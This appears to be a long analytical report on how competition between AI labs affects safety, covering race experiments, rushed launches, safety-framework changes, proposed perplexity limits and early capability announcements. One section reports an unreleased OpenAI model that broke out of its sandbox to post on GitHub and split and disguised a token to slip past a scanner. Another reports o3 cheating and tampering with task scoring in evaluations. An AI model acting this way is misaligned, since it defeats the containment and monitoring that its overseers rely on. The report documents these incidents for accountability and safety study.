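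Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, and the results supported neither. Players were no more careful under a 90 percent maximum than under a 60 percent one, and a separate test of their willingness to take risks didn't predict how they played. The researchers added the 10 percent group later.

Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. In the fullest statistical model, an unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8 for a player who was level and had just played Safe. Players who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it later.

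The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just played Safe, each additional step of lead cut the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter. That result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the researchers left out players' first moves (p = 0.113). For a player who had just played Unsafe against a safe opponent, the estimates link a larger lead to slightly more risk-taking.

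These were short games between strangers, and unsafe players could hurt only themselves, whereas a lab's failures can also hurt the public. The design can't prove that an opponent's move caused the next one, because both players were reacting to everything that had happened earlier in the game. Han's funding came partly from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned for pauses in AI development. The result about copying an opponent is still the more useful one for understanding labs, because it suggests that one lab's haste can spread to others whose leaders aren't especially inclined to take risks.

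### Google's Bard, 2022–2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google had been developing similar chatbots but had held them back, partly over concerns about accuracy and its reputation. In December the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red" over the new competitor. The following month the newspaper reported that Google planned a "green lane" to speed up its reviews of AI products.

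Google announced Bard on 6 February 2023. Within days, it had released a faulty advertisement for the chatbot and Alphabet's shares had fallen. Bloomberg's *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023) drew on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. According to the article, one employee told colleagues in February that Bard was "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it. Other testers reported that it gave dangerous advice about landing a plane and scuba diving.

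In March 2023, members of Google's responsible AI team warned in a risk evaluation that Bard wasn't ready. Bloomberg reported that Jen Gennai, who led the team's governance work, overruled the evaluation. *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution* (New York Times, 2023) reported that she had removed the recommendation against release and played down the risks. Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March.

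Gennai disputed this account. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders, who approved a limited experimental launch with extra guardrails and disclaimers. In her view, the reviewers weren't supposed to decide whether an experiment should go ahead. Google also pointed out that it had limited who could use the experiment.

Both sides agree that the reviewers raised objections, that Gennai changed their document, and that Bard went ahead. They disagree about what her changes did and how much say the reviewers should have had. Outsiders can't determine what the changes did without both versions of the document. The evidence that ChatGPT influenced the timing is stronger, because Google reorganised its work and planned faster reviews soon after ChatGPT appeared. Bard, which Google rushed, was prone to giving false and sometimes dangerous advice,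 a more ordinary hazard than the catastrophic risks that safety frameworks now cover.

### OpenAI's "code red", 2025

Three years after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI was the company responding to a rival. It had launched products close to Google's before, presenting GPT-4o a day before Google's developer conference in May 2024. On 18 November 2025 Google released Gemini 3, which beat OpenAI's models on many benchmarks. On 1 December Altman told staff in a memo, reported by The Information and the Wall Street Journal, that the company was in a "code red" and had to improve ChatGPT. He postponed other projects, including advertising and agents for health and shopping.

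A few days later The Verge, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI had moved up the release of GPT-5.2 from later in December to around the 9th. The model came out on 11 December. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that it had been in development for many months and that the code red wasn't the reason for releasing it that week, though she said the extra resources had helped.

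According to the Wall Street Journal, executives overruled some employees who had asked for a later date so that they could improve the model. The Journal, which cited people familiar with the matter, didn't say that the employees wanted the time for safety evaluations. Later retellings in which executives overruled a safety team therefore go further than the evidence. A few more weeks might have improved the model's writing, coding, safeguards or all three.

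OpenAI published a system card for GPT-5.2 on the day of release, so the haste didn't produce an obvious gap in its reporting, but the card can't show what OpenAI would have found with more time. The case is fairly good evidence that a rival's launch changed OpenAI's priorities, weaker evidence that it changed the release date, and very weak evidence that it cut safety testing. The code red also delayed products that could have earned money, including advertising, so competition didn't speed up everything.

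### How competition entered the safety frameworks

OpenAI once promised in its charter to stop competing with another careful project, and to assist it, if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence first. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) notes that the charter warned of a late race "without time for adequate safety precautions".

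OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lower requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

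OpenAI reasons that safeguards on one model do less good if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. If a terrorist can use an unprotected model, a filter on ChatGPT may mainly hinder biologists doing legitimate work. The clause's conditions, especially the duty to announce any change, also make it more restrained than its critics sometimes suggest.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of OpenAI, told Fortune that the company was signalling that none of its safety promises were fixed. The clause also ties OpenAI's minimum standard to the least careful lab in the field. Safeguards could be "more protective" than none at all and still be much weaker than OpenAI had originally required. And the company decides for itself whether the added harm is meaningful, when it has a commercial reason to say no.

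Anthropic changed its policy in stages. In the 2023 version, the company promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It also promised to define its ASL-4 safety level before training models that needed the level below, ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the policy still lacked the detailed tests for ASL-4 warning signs that the company had promised.

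Anthropic replied that the 2023 version was out of date, that its current policy did define ASL-4 capability thresholds, and that changes went through a formal process, including board approval. It had also recorded the change in a marked-up copy of the policy on its website. The dispute was partly about how prominently a company should announce such changes. But the article also quoted an unnamed senior safety researcher at a leading lab, who predicted in February 2024 that voluntary rules would work only until AI came close to human level, when competitive pressure would take over.

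Two years after that prediction, Anthropic dropped its unilateral pledge to pause and named competition as a reason. Version 3.0 of its policy, issued in February 2026, still allows for a delay if the company believes that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant, but the company no longer promises to stop if it lacks a significant lead. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping training while competitors raced ahead. The company argued that if careful developers paused, careless ones would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

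Every lab can make this argument, and if each considers itself more careful than the others, none of them stops. Chris Painter of METR told TIME that the change showed Anthropic's methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with its models' capabilities. He also worried that without firm thresholds, danger could rise gradually with no single moment that set off an alarm.

In the race model, when nobody knows any team's capability, a team that leaves makes the race safer, as long as there was some risk to begin with. In the five-team example with e = 1, one departure lowers the chance of disaster from 70 to about 63 percent. But the model gives every team the same incentives and the same safety level. Anthropic's case for competing depends on being more careful than the labs that would remain, and on having enough influence over them to outweigh the pressure it adds. Outsiders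 can check, at least in part, whether it is more careful. Whether its influence outweighs the added pressure is much harder to test, and critics have good reason to ask for evidence.

### Attempts to slow down together

If no lab will stop alone, the alternative is an agreement that binds them all. Experts seem to think the problem is serious but can be reduced. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 specialists in late 2025. The panel put the chance of catastrophic harm from competitive dynamics within five years at 16.6 percent if organisations and governments carried on as usual. Assuming practical countermeasures, it put the chance at 10 percent or lower.

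These are averages of people's beliefs, and "catastrophic" includes financial losses above $100 billion as well as more than a million deaths.

An open letter on the idea of a common pace, *Pacing the Frontier*, had appeared by July 2026. On 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published *An Alien Mind*, an essay about the prospect of machines smarter than people. He called the idea of racing at all costs "absurd" given the stakes (excerpted in Willison, 2026). The strongest argument he saw for continuing quickly was that society will need powerful AI to defend itself against other AI.

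Six days later Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside the labs, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed on its own to having the outside evaluators. Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing, but neither chief executive committed his company to a slower schedule.

The most concrete proposal came from Pachocki on 22 November. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that labs should compare their models by how well they predict text. Before it writes anything, a model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The usual score is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

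L = −(1/N) Σ log p(correct token)

L is the cross-entropy loss, or log-perplexity, and a lower score means better predictions. OpenAI measured it on parts of its internal code that it kept out of training, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026). GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is standard, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37 percent and GPT-4 about 40 percent.

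New abilities have appeared as the score fell. A model at about 0.76, or 47 percent, began answering open mathematical problems that OpenAI had been posing for over a year. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki expects more such jumps between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know what they will be. He also thinks AI could help produce many rapid advances in training as soon as 2027.

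Pachocki wants labs to agree on a score that none of them will exceed until they can monitor models better. One condition for exceeding it could be a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. After meeting the condition, the labs would move on to the next limit.

Altman endorsed the plan. But Pachocki did not name a first limit or a starting date, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. It is also unclear who would check whether a lab had met the condition, according to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). The Vanguard USA found no sign in early coverage that any other developer had agreed.

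Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a measure. Labs use different data and split text into tokens differently, so their scores aren't directly comparable. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief raised this objection. The score also covers only pretraining, the first stage of building a model. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reads GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 as scoring about the same, though they came nearly three years apart. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that period, which came from later training and from teaching models to reason step by step.

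Pachocki acknowledged several of these problems and suggested using other measurements as well. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, thought perplexity was still a better basis for limits than computing power, because labs keep finding ways to get more from the same chips.

Pachocki conceded that publishing the scores also gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. In Armstrong's model, that kind of openness can make a lab with a narrow lead take more risks. But labs that agree on shared safety measures need a way to check that the others are complying. OpenAI's scores are a start, but they come from its own code, so outsiders can't tell which rival a given limit would stop first.

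### Would an agreement be legal?

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors because companies often use them to raise prices or keep out newcomers. Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, considers several kinds of cooperation, including testing one another's models, sharing accident reports, pooling computing power, and agreeing to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold. The legal concerns he identifies include restrictions on output, which could arise from a joint pause, and exchanges of commercially sensitive information, which could arise from privately sharing perplexity scores.

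Labs already cooperate on some safety work. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a 2025 pilot, and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have an arrangement for sharing safety information. Neither activity restricts when a company can launch, but an agreed limit on training would directly affect how quickly the companies improve their products.

In 2024, Anthropic asked regulators what kinds of safety coordination the law allows. That year, federal agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, in place since 2000. Felstead argues that fear of an investigation can discourage labs from coordinating even if they would win in court. He suggests new guidance, or legislation modelled on existing protections for joint research.

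Labs can also use uncertainty about antitrust law as an excuse not to slow down. Antitrust law doesn't prevent a company from slowing down on its own, or from asking Congress to impose the same limit on everyone. There is also good reason to keep regulators involved, because a few large companies that agree on how far AI may advance could write the limit to suit themselves, and a smaller rival might have no say.

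Government involvement could reduce both problems but has been limited so far. Altman has said the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading labs signed in September, already commits them to developing safety standards, and that perplexity could be part of that work. The accord is voluntary and can't change antitrust law. President Trump has opposed broad restrictions on AI development, while Democrats, who won control of Congress in November, may push for tougher rules.

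## Announcing a model's achievements before its safety is settled

A lab can answer a rival without releasing a model by announcing what the model has achieved while staff are still testing it, since neither OpenAI's safety framework nor Anthropic's requires a review before such a claim. Between December 2024 and November 2026, both companies drew wide attention for the achievements of models that the public couldn't use. Such announcements benefit a lab, but they may also make its leaders more reluctant to hold the model back if testers later find something wrong.

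### What a lab gains

Mathematical results are good advertising for an AI lab because outsiders can check them. Few safety results could get a lab an endorsement that is as easy to verify. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture about points on a plane that Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Outside mathematicians had checked the proof, and the announcement quoted Fields Medalist Tim Gowers calling the result "a milestone in AI mathematics". The news "shook the mathematical world", according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.

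OpenAI also wrote that the same reasoning ability would be useful in biology, engineering and medicine, which have many more paying customers than geometry does. The News International's *Anthropic's stock market debut overshadowed by AI's claim to solve maths mystery* reports that several mathematicians have raised concerns about AI companies publicising mathematical results to demonstrate their commercial capabilities.

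Impressive models also attract talented people to AI labs, though not always to the lab that built the model. Levent Alpöge, a number theorist with a fellowship at Harvard, decided to leave academia after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023. He later called the model "instantly the most interesting thing humanity had ever created", but the lab he joined, in 2024, was Anthropic.

Alpöge was also at the centre of the clearest known case of a lab hurrying to claim priority. *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*, a Wall Street Journal article in Hindustan Times, describes how he posted the words "Augustus Mirabilis" on X on 31 August 2026. People at OpenAI took this to mean that Anthropic had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million reward. The next day OpenAI set a powerful model to work on a group of mathematical problems, using millions of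 dollars' worth of computing. About a week later it announced a solution to the Millennium Prize Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. Alpöge had been working on the same problem for a year with a mathematician at New York University, and a bitter dispute over credit followed.

### How an announcement can raise the cost of stopping

Suppose a lab has a finished model and must either release it on schedule or hold it for more testing. Let p be the chance that the model has a serious flaw, L the total loss the flaw would cause, and s the share of that loss that the company would bear. Releasing the model then costs the company p × s × L on average. Let D be the cost of delay, including lost sales and damage to its reputation. A company that wants to minimise its own expected losses should hold the model if

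p × s × L > D

Dividing both sides by s × L gives the threshold, D/(s × L). The company holds the model if the chance of a flaw is above the threshold and releases it if the chance is below.

In a hypothetical example where D is $50 million, L is $2 billion and the company bears the whole loss, the threshold is 2.5 percent. Suppose the lab has already announced the model's achievements. Customers have put off buying a rival's product, and journalists will ask why the model hasn't appeared. If this adds $150 million to D, the threshold rises to 10 percent. The company now releases a model with a 6 percent chance of a serious flaw, which it would have kept testing if it hadn't made the announcement, even though the test results are the same.

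| Share of the loss the company bears (s) | Threshold without an announcement | Threshold after an announcement | Threshold if publicity also doubles the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 10% | 5% |
| 0.25 | 10% | 40% | 20% |

The lower row shows how much worse the problem becomes when outsiders bear most of the harm. After the announcement, a company that bears a quarter of the loss would release a model with a 39 percent chance of a serious flaw. The total expected loss would be $780 million, but the company's share would be $195 million, slightly less than the $200 million it would lose by waiting.

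The last column covers an opposing effect. A famous model's failure gets more press coverage than an obscure one's, and a lab that has boasted about a model may lose more customers when it fails. In the example, the company's loss from failure would have to quadruple, to $8 billion, to cancel out the announcement's effect on D. Nobody has measured either effect for a real lab, so we can't use the rule to tell which is larger.

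Not all the gains from an announcement raise D. A customer promised a product may leave if it is late, but a proof remains valid, and the lab keeps the credit for it, even if the model never goes on sale. An announcement that includes a release date should therefore make stopping more expensive than one that only reports a mathematical result.

The rule is too simple in several other ways. It assumes a delay removes the danger. If extra testing would find and fix only half of serious flaws, the delay prevents half as much harm, so every threshold in the table doubles. The rule treats p as a known number, but leaders have to estimate it from incomplete tests and may prefer a low estimate. The calculation leaves out the people who would have benefited from an earlier release, and it puts a price on deaths. Finally, a model can do damage before its release, as OpenAI discovered in 2026.

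### OpenAI's o3, December 2024 to April 2025

On 20 December 2024, Altman ended 12 days of product announcements by presenting o3, a model that OpenAI wasn't yet releasing. Using a great deal of computing power, o3 scored 87.5 percent on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that had been very difficult for earlier models. It also scored about 25 percent on FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, compared with less than 2 percent for earlier models.

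OpenAI acknowledged that the safety work was unfinished. On the day Altman announced the scores, it invited outside safety researchers to apply for early access by 10 January 2025, so their testing hadn't begun. OpenAI didn't give a full account of which internal evaluations it had finished by then.

Altman said a smaller version, o3-mini, would come out around the end of January and the full model soon after. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January. On 12 February, Altman said the company would no longer release o3 separately and would build its technology into GPT-5. He reversed that decision on 4 April, and o3 came out on 16 April with a system card. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that o3 didn't reach the High threshold in any tracked category.

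The safety results in the system card don't show whether the model that attracted attention in OpenAI's December presentation was safe, because they are for a different model. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the puzzles, reported after the release that the public o3 was not the model it had tested in December. The public version scored 53 percent on the puzzles at its medium setting.

The case is also weak evidence that announcing a model forces a company to release it as planned. OpenAI missed its first rough date for o3 by more than two months and for a while planned not to release it separately at all. Altman attributed these changes to product plans, not safety, but they show that a company can delay a model it has widely publicised.

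### The geometry result and the paused model, May to July 2026

In May, OpenAI's internal model solved a problem about how many pairs among n points can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured that the number could grow only very slightly faster than n. The model found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) such pairs for infinitely many n, where δ is a fixed positive number. Even a small δ is enough to disprove the conjecture, and Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014.

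OpenAI's announcement described a general-purpose model that could keep a long, complicated argument coherent. The announcement didn't mention any safety evaluation, incident or plan for release. Two months later, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed that the same persistence had caused problems inside the company.

- By about 11 May, the model had bypassed its restrictions and posted to GitHub, a public site for sharing code. This date follows from Transformer's estimate that OpenAI disclosed the incident at least 10 weeks after it happened.
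- On 20 May, OpenAI announced the geometry result.
- On a date that OpenAI hasn't given, it paused the model's internal use.
- Several weeks before 20 July, it began to restore limited access.
- On 20 July, it disclosed the incidents and the pause.

The GitHub incident began with a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which were to submit results on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to keep it off the internet. Earlier models had given up when they met the same obstacle.

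In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it had been given. A scanner detected an authentication token, which works like a password, and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled them while its program was running, so that the whole token never passed through the scanner. It stated in its comments that it was doing this to get around the scanner.

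The tests that would have caught this behaviour did not yet exist on 20 May. OpenAI says its existing evaluations had missed the problem, and staff built new ones from the incidents. They also trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that examines a whole sequence of actions and can pause the session. When they replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and staff judged whatever got through to be low severity. OpenAI hasn't said whether it had begun the evaluations for a public release.

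If Transformer's estimate is right, the GitHub incident happened more than a week before the announcement. The people who wrote the announcement may not have known about the incident or understood its importance, and OpenAI may even have paused the model by then. But the company knew about both the incident and the achievement by July at the latest, and until then the public knew only about the achievement.

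No law required OpenAI to pause the model. If it did so after 20 May, when the system had already won the company worldwide admiration, the pause suggests that a lab can still stop a model after it has been praised. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon called the pause a good sign for safety, because staff loved the model and worked more slowly without it. But OpenAI hadn't promised the model to customers, so stopping it probably hurt the company much less than cancelling a launch would have. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s maths-cracking AI kept escaping its sandbox, so it pulled the plug* observed that the company had "quietly turned it back on" by the time it told the public.

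The model's training technique was harder to withdraw. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub post, but other contestants had already seen and used the method. Several later records cite it, and a version of Anthropic's Claude built on it.

### The race for famous theorems, August to November 2026

After May, OpenAI and Anthropic moved on to more famous problems. The most prized was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where the zeta function equals zero. This function is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The table shows the sequence of the two companies' announcements.

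| Date (2026) | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 August | | Announces progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis |
| 31 August | | Alpöge posts "Augustus Mirabilis" |
| 1 September | Starts its large effort on mathematical problems | |
| About 8 September | Announces a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem | |
| 6 October | Publishes 722 mathematical manuscripts | First entry in Alpöge's timeline of the Riemann proof |
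| 15 November | | Alpöge asks Amodei about announcing a result |
| 19 November | | Shares begin trading |
| 20 November | | Alpöge announces a proof of the Riemann hypothesis |

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributed the 722 manuscripts to the unreleased model that had produced the Navier–Stokes solution. Many included proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI warned that results without such a check might contain errors. The claims included a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, called it "a colossal shock" in Mint's *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*.

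It is unknown which safety evaluations were pending for this model in September and October. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but this doesn't show whether the model that produced it would stay within a sandbox. The May model had passed a correctness check but had not stayed within its sandbox.

A race to announce results can put pressure on safety even if the lab never intends to sell the model, because someone has to run it to get the result. In the September effort, OpenAI gave a powerful unreleased model a very large amount of computing power one day after a rumour about a competitor. OpenAI may have completed all the necessary reviews before this internal use, but no public record shows whether it did.

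Anthropic's own first announcement, *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), was cautious. It reported that an unreleased research version of Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but in the attempt had raised the known minimum proportion of the zeta function's zeros that satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6 percent to 67.2 percent. The company wrote that it didn't expect the same techniques to lead to a full proof.

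Alpöge claimed the full proof 102 days later, after six weeks of work with a non-public version of Claude. He published 17 million lines of Lean code on his personal website, with a four-page note. Within a day, two independent groups announced they had "full confidence" in the proof. Andrew Sutherland, a researcher at MIT, told Bloomberg he had verified the code on his own computer, according to Mint. Mathematicians will need much longer to understand the argument, and Alpöge has acknowledged that he doesn't yet understand all of it.

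The public also doesn't know which safety evaluations were pending for this version of Claude. Anthropic declined to comment on the claim, and Alpöge's note is about mathematics. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic has judged this model risky enough to trigger its 30-day reporting rule for internal models.

### Was the timing commercial?

Alpöge published his note the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. TechRadar's *Claude helps Anthropic mathematician solve a 167-year-old math problem* reports that he called the timing "horrible" and rejected "an obvious cynical view" of it. He says the proof came together late on Sunday 15 November and that he then messaged Amodei a question beginning "Hypothetically".

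The longest quotations from the note appear in Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026), a repost on a site that is otherwise a weak source. Alpöge writes that "there was a constraint to respect" and takes sole responsibility for feeling unable to wait any longer. He doesn't identify the constraint, but it may have been legal, since American law restricts what a company can say publicly around a share offering.

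The dates give his denial some support. Anthropic had priced and sold its shares on 18 November, and a company that wanted to use the proof to sell them would have done better to announce it earlier that week. The decision also seems to have been at least partly his own. He had wanted to solve this problem since his student days, and a scientist's desire to be first can create as much hurry as a chief executive's desire for investment.

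His denial doesn't rule out a commercial benefit. Anthropic's staff own shares, and the company gained a lot of publicity whatever Alpöge's motives were. Mint suggested that investors might take comfort from the proof, although Freedom Bunker reports that the share price was falling towards the offer price that Friday morning. Only Alpöge's side of the conversation with Amodei is public. The episode is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic's leaders timed a capability announcement for investors, but better evidence that they can influence when one appears, because Alpöge asked first and waited five days.

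### The case for announcing early

Labs can argue that announcing a model isn't the same as releasing it. Publishing a proof doesn't give anyone access to the model that found it, and the lab can keep testing the model for months afterwards. This is a strong answer to critics who treat a research result as a reckless launch, but it is less reassuring about models like the one OpenAI paused, which reached the public internet while only employees had access to it. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson said in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026).

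The public also benefits from knowing what labs have built. Without the mathematical announcements, outsiders might have judged AI by the products on sale and badly underestimated it. Lawmakers can't prepare for abilities they haven't heard of. Other researchers also benefit, because they can use a valid proof immediately. A rule against early announcements would limit this knowledge to the labs and whoever they chose to tell.

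These benefits depend on what the lab includes. OpenAI's May announcement described a new ability but omitted the behaviour that came with it. A lab could attach a short statement to any such announcement, listing completed safety evaluations, those still under way, and any serious incidents. It might have to withhold details that would help an attacker, but it could still disclose that a test was unfinished.

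Mills interviewed more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that many employees no longer think their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Some want to stop training new ones, while others think the problem can be solved. Several said they feared executives would put profits before safety. The sources are anonymous, and Mills doesn't connect their concerns to a particular mathematical model, but their number makes the report hard to dismiss as one person's grievance.

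In response, OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security, and that it might hold models back "even when it costs us".

One proposal in Mills' article is to keep the strongest models inside the labs and offer outsiders the benefits through products for science, mathematics and business. In the threshold rule, this would lower D, because a lab could earn money from a model without releasing it. It would also give the lab a reason to use the model more inside the company, where outsiders see the least.

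### Escalation of commitment

Psychologists use the term "escalation of commitment" for people's tendency to put more into a failing course of action because they chose it. In the classic experiment, Barry Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), 240 business students played an executive who divides research money between two parts of a company. Some chose which part should receive the first $10 million, while others learned that a predecessor had made the choice. All then saw how the chosen part had performed and divided another $20 million. After bad results, students who had made the first choice gave that part about $13 million on average, compared with about $9 million from students who had inherited the choice.

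A leader who has personally praised a model and then sees a bad test result is in a somewhat similar position to Staw's students. But the students were spending imaginary money and faced no regulators, rivals or injured customers. The experiment also tested the effect of being responsible for an earlier decision, not the effect of a public boast.

Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard came closer to that question in a 1955 experiment. They asked people to judge the lengths of lines while other members of the group gave wrong answers. Participants who had first written down and signed their own judgments gave in to the group less often. Commitment makes people less likely to change their minds, which helped here because their first judgments were usually right. It is dangerous only when the new information is better than the old.

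Neither experiment shows that announcements cause AI labs to release unsafe models. A leader who launches after a bad test result may not be showing this bias. In the earlier example, a 6 percent chance of a flaw justified a delay before the announcement but a release after it, purely because the announcement made delay more expensive. At 12 percent, the expected loss from releasing would be $240 million, more than the $200 million cost of delay. A leader who still went ahead would be acting against the company's interest, and escalation would be one possible explanation. Outsiders almost never know these numbers for a real launch, so they can't tell whether the leader was biased or had weighed the costs.

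The known cases don't consistently show escalation either. OpenAI changed its plans for o3 after demonstrating it, and later cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It also paused the model behind the geometry result, though perhaps before announcing that result. These decisions are easier to see than a leader quietly explaining away a worrying result, so they can't be used to estimate how often escalation happens.

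Later research tested ways to reduce the effect. In *Deescalation Strategies* (1992), Itamar Simonson and Staw found that people were less likely to keep funding a failing choice if they had set minimum targets in advance, or if they expected others to judge how they made the decision and not only how it turned out. Before announcing a model's achievements, a lab could apply the first idea by writing down which test results would stop the release.

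## What a fixed launch date does to safety testing

Most safety evaluations come late in a model's development, so when the launch date is fixed, delays in earlier work reduce the time for testing. If training ends two weeks late, testers lose two weeks. They can cut tests or start on an earlier checkpoint, and their report may have to wait until after the launch. The people who decide on the release also have less time to read the findings and ask for changes.

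### Why days matter

Some dangers take months to find. OpenAI gave testers six months with GPT-4, and one tester told the Financial Times that some dangerous abilities were found only after two months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025).

Suppose testers are equally likely to find a certain flaw on any given day and need 60 days on average. The chance that they find it within t days is

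1 − e^(−t/60)

If a safety team needs a hypothetical 60 days on average to find a particular flaw in a model, with the same chance of success each day, it has an 11 percent chance of finding the flaw within one week, 22 percent within 15 days, 37 percent within four weeks and 95 percent within six months. A bigger team or better tools would shorten the average, but the team would have to work about 26 times as fast to do six months of searching in a week.

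Testers also need many attempts, because a model may misbehave only occasionally. In its system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI reported that METR had caught o3 trying to cheat in roughly 1 percent of its attempts at tasks. If each attempt carried an independent 1 percent chance of cheating, testers would have about a 40 percent chance of seeing it in 50 attempts, and would need about 300 attempts for a 95 percent chance. But the rate varied by task. METR found that o3 successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs of a task that asked it to speed up a computation. Testers who skipped that task to save time could have seen much less cheating.

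A fixed launch date can also limit elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform at its best. Testers try different prompts and build "scaffolds", software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. METR had only a short time with o3 and used simple scaffolds, and it expected that more effort would produce higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. Testers sometimes do little elicitation even without a launch to meet. METR spent about one working day on it for each of the models it tested from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen.

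### GPT-4o, May 2024

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that handles text, images and sound, on 13 May 2024. It was the company's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, which was five months old. Two months after the launch, the Washington Post reported that some members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the tests to meet the launch date OpenAI's leaders had chosen.

The Post relied on three people who spoke anonymously because they feared retaliation. Before testing began, OpenAI had invited employees to a party celebrating the model. One of the three complained that the company had planned the party before it knew whether the launch was safe, and said, "We basically failed at the process." Testers squeezed the evaluations into one week, although some employees objected.

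OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. She said it had run extensive internal and external tests and held back some audio and visual features to continue its safety work. OpenAI also promised to allow more time in future.

A representative of the Preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, said the team had realized in April that time would be tight and had agreed on a fallback with Mira Murati and other leaders. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. A few weeks before the launch, the representative said, staff began "dry runs" so that they could start testing as soon as they received the final model. They also arranged for human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands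 of dollars. The representative thought a week had been enough to complete the tests, but called the timing "squeezed" and said the team had decided not to do it that way again.

Both sides therefore agree that the tests took one week and that this wasn't a good way to run them, but they disagree about whether the week was adequate. OpenAI's best answer is the fallback, which allowed it to reject the new version without cancelling the launch. In terms of the threshold rule, the company had less to lose by stopping. The dry runs also saved testers time on logistics.

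The preparations were less helpful to the people reading the results. The team warned the Safety Advisory Group beforehand that it would have limited time to analyse them. Rehearsing could speed up the tests, but the group would still have to work out what any unexpected result meant.

The article is good evidence that OpenAI set the launch date first and made the testing fit it. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI released a model it believed to be dangerous, because the employees who complained mostly expected GPT-4o to pass. OpenAI published the system card on 8 August, 12 weeks after the launch, and rated the model's overall risk as medium, a level at which the framework allowed release.

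### Google's event and the Raine lawsuit

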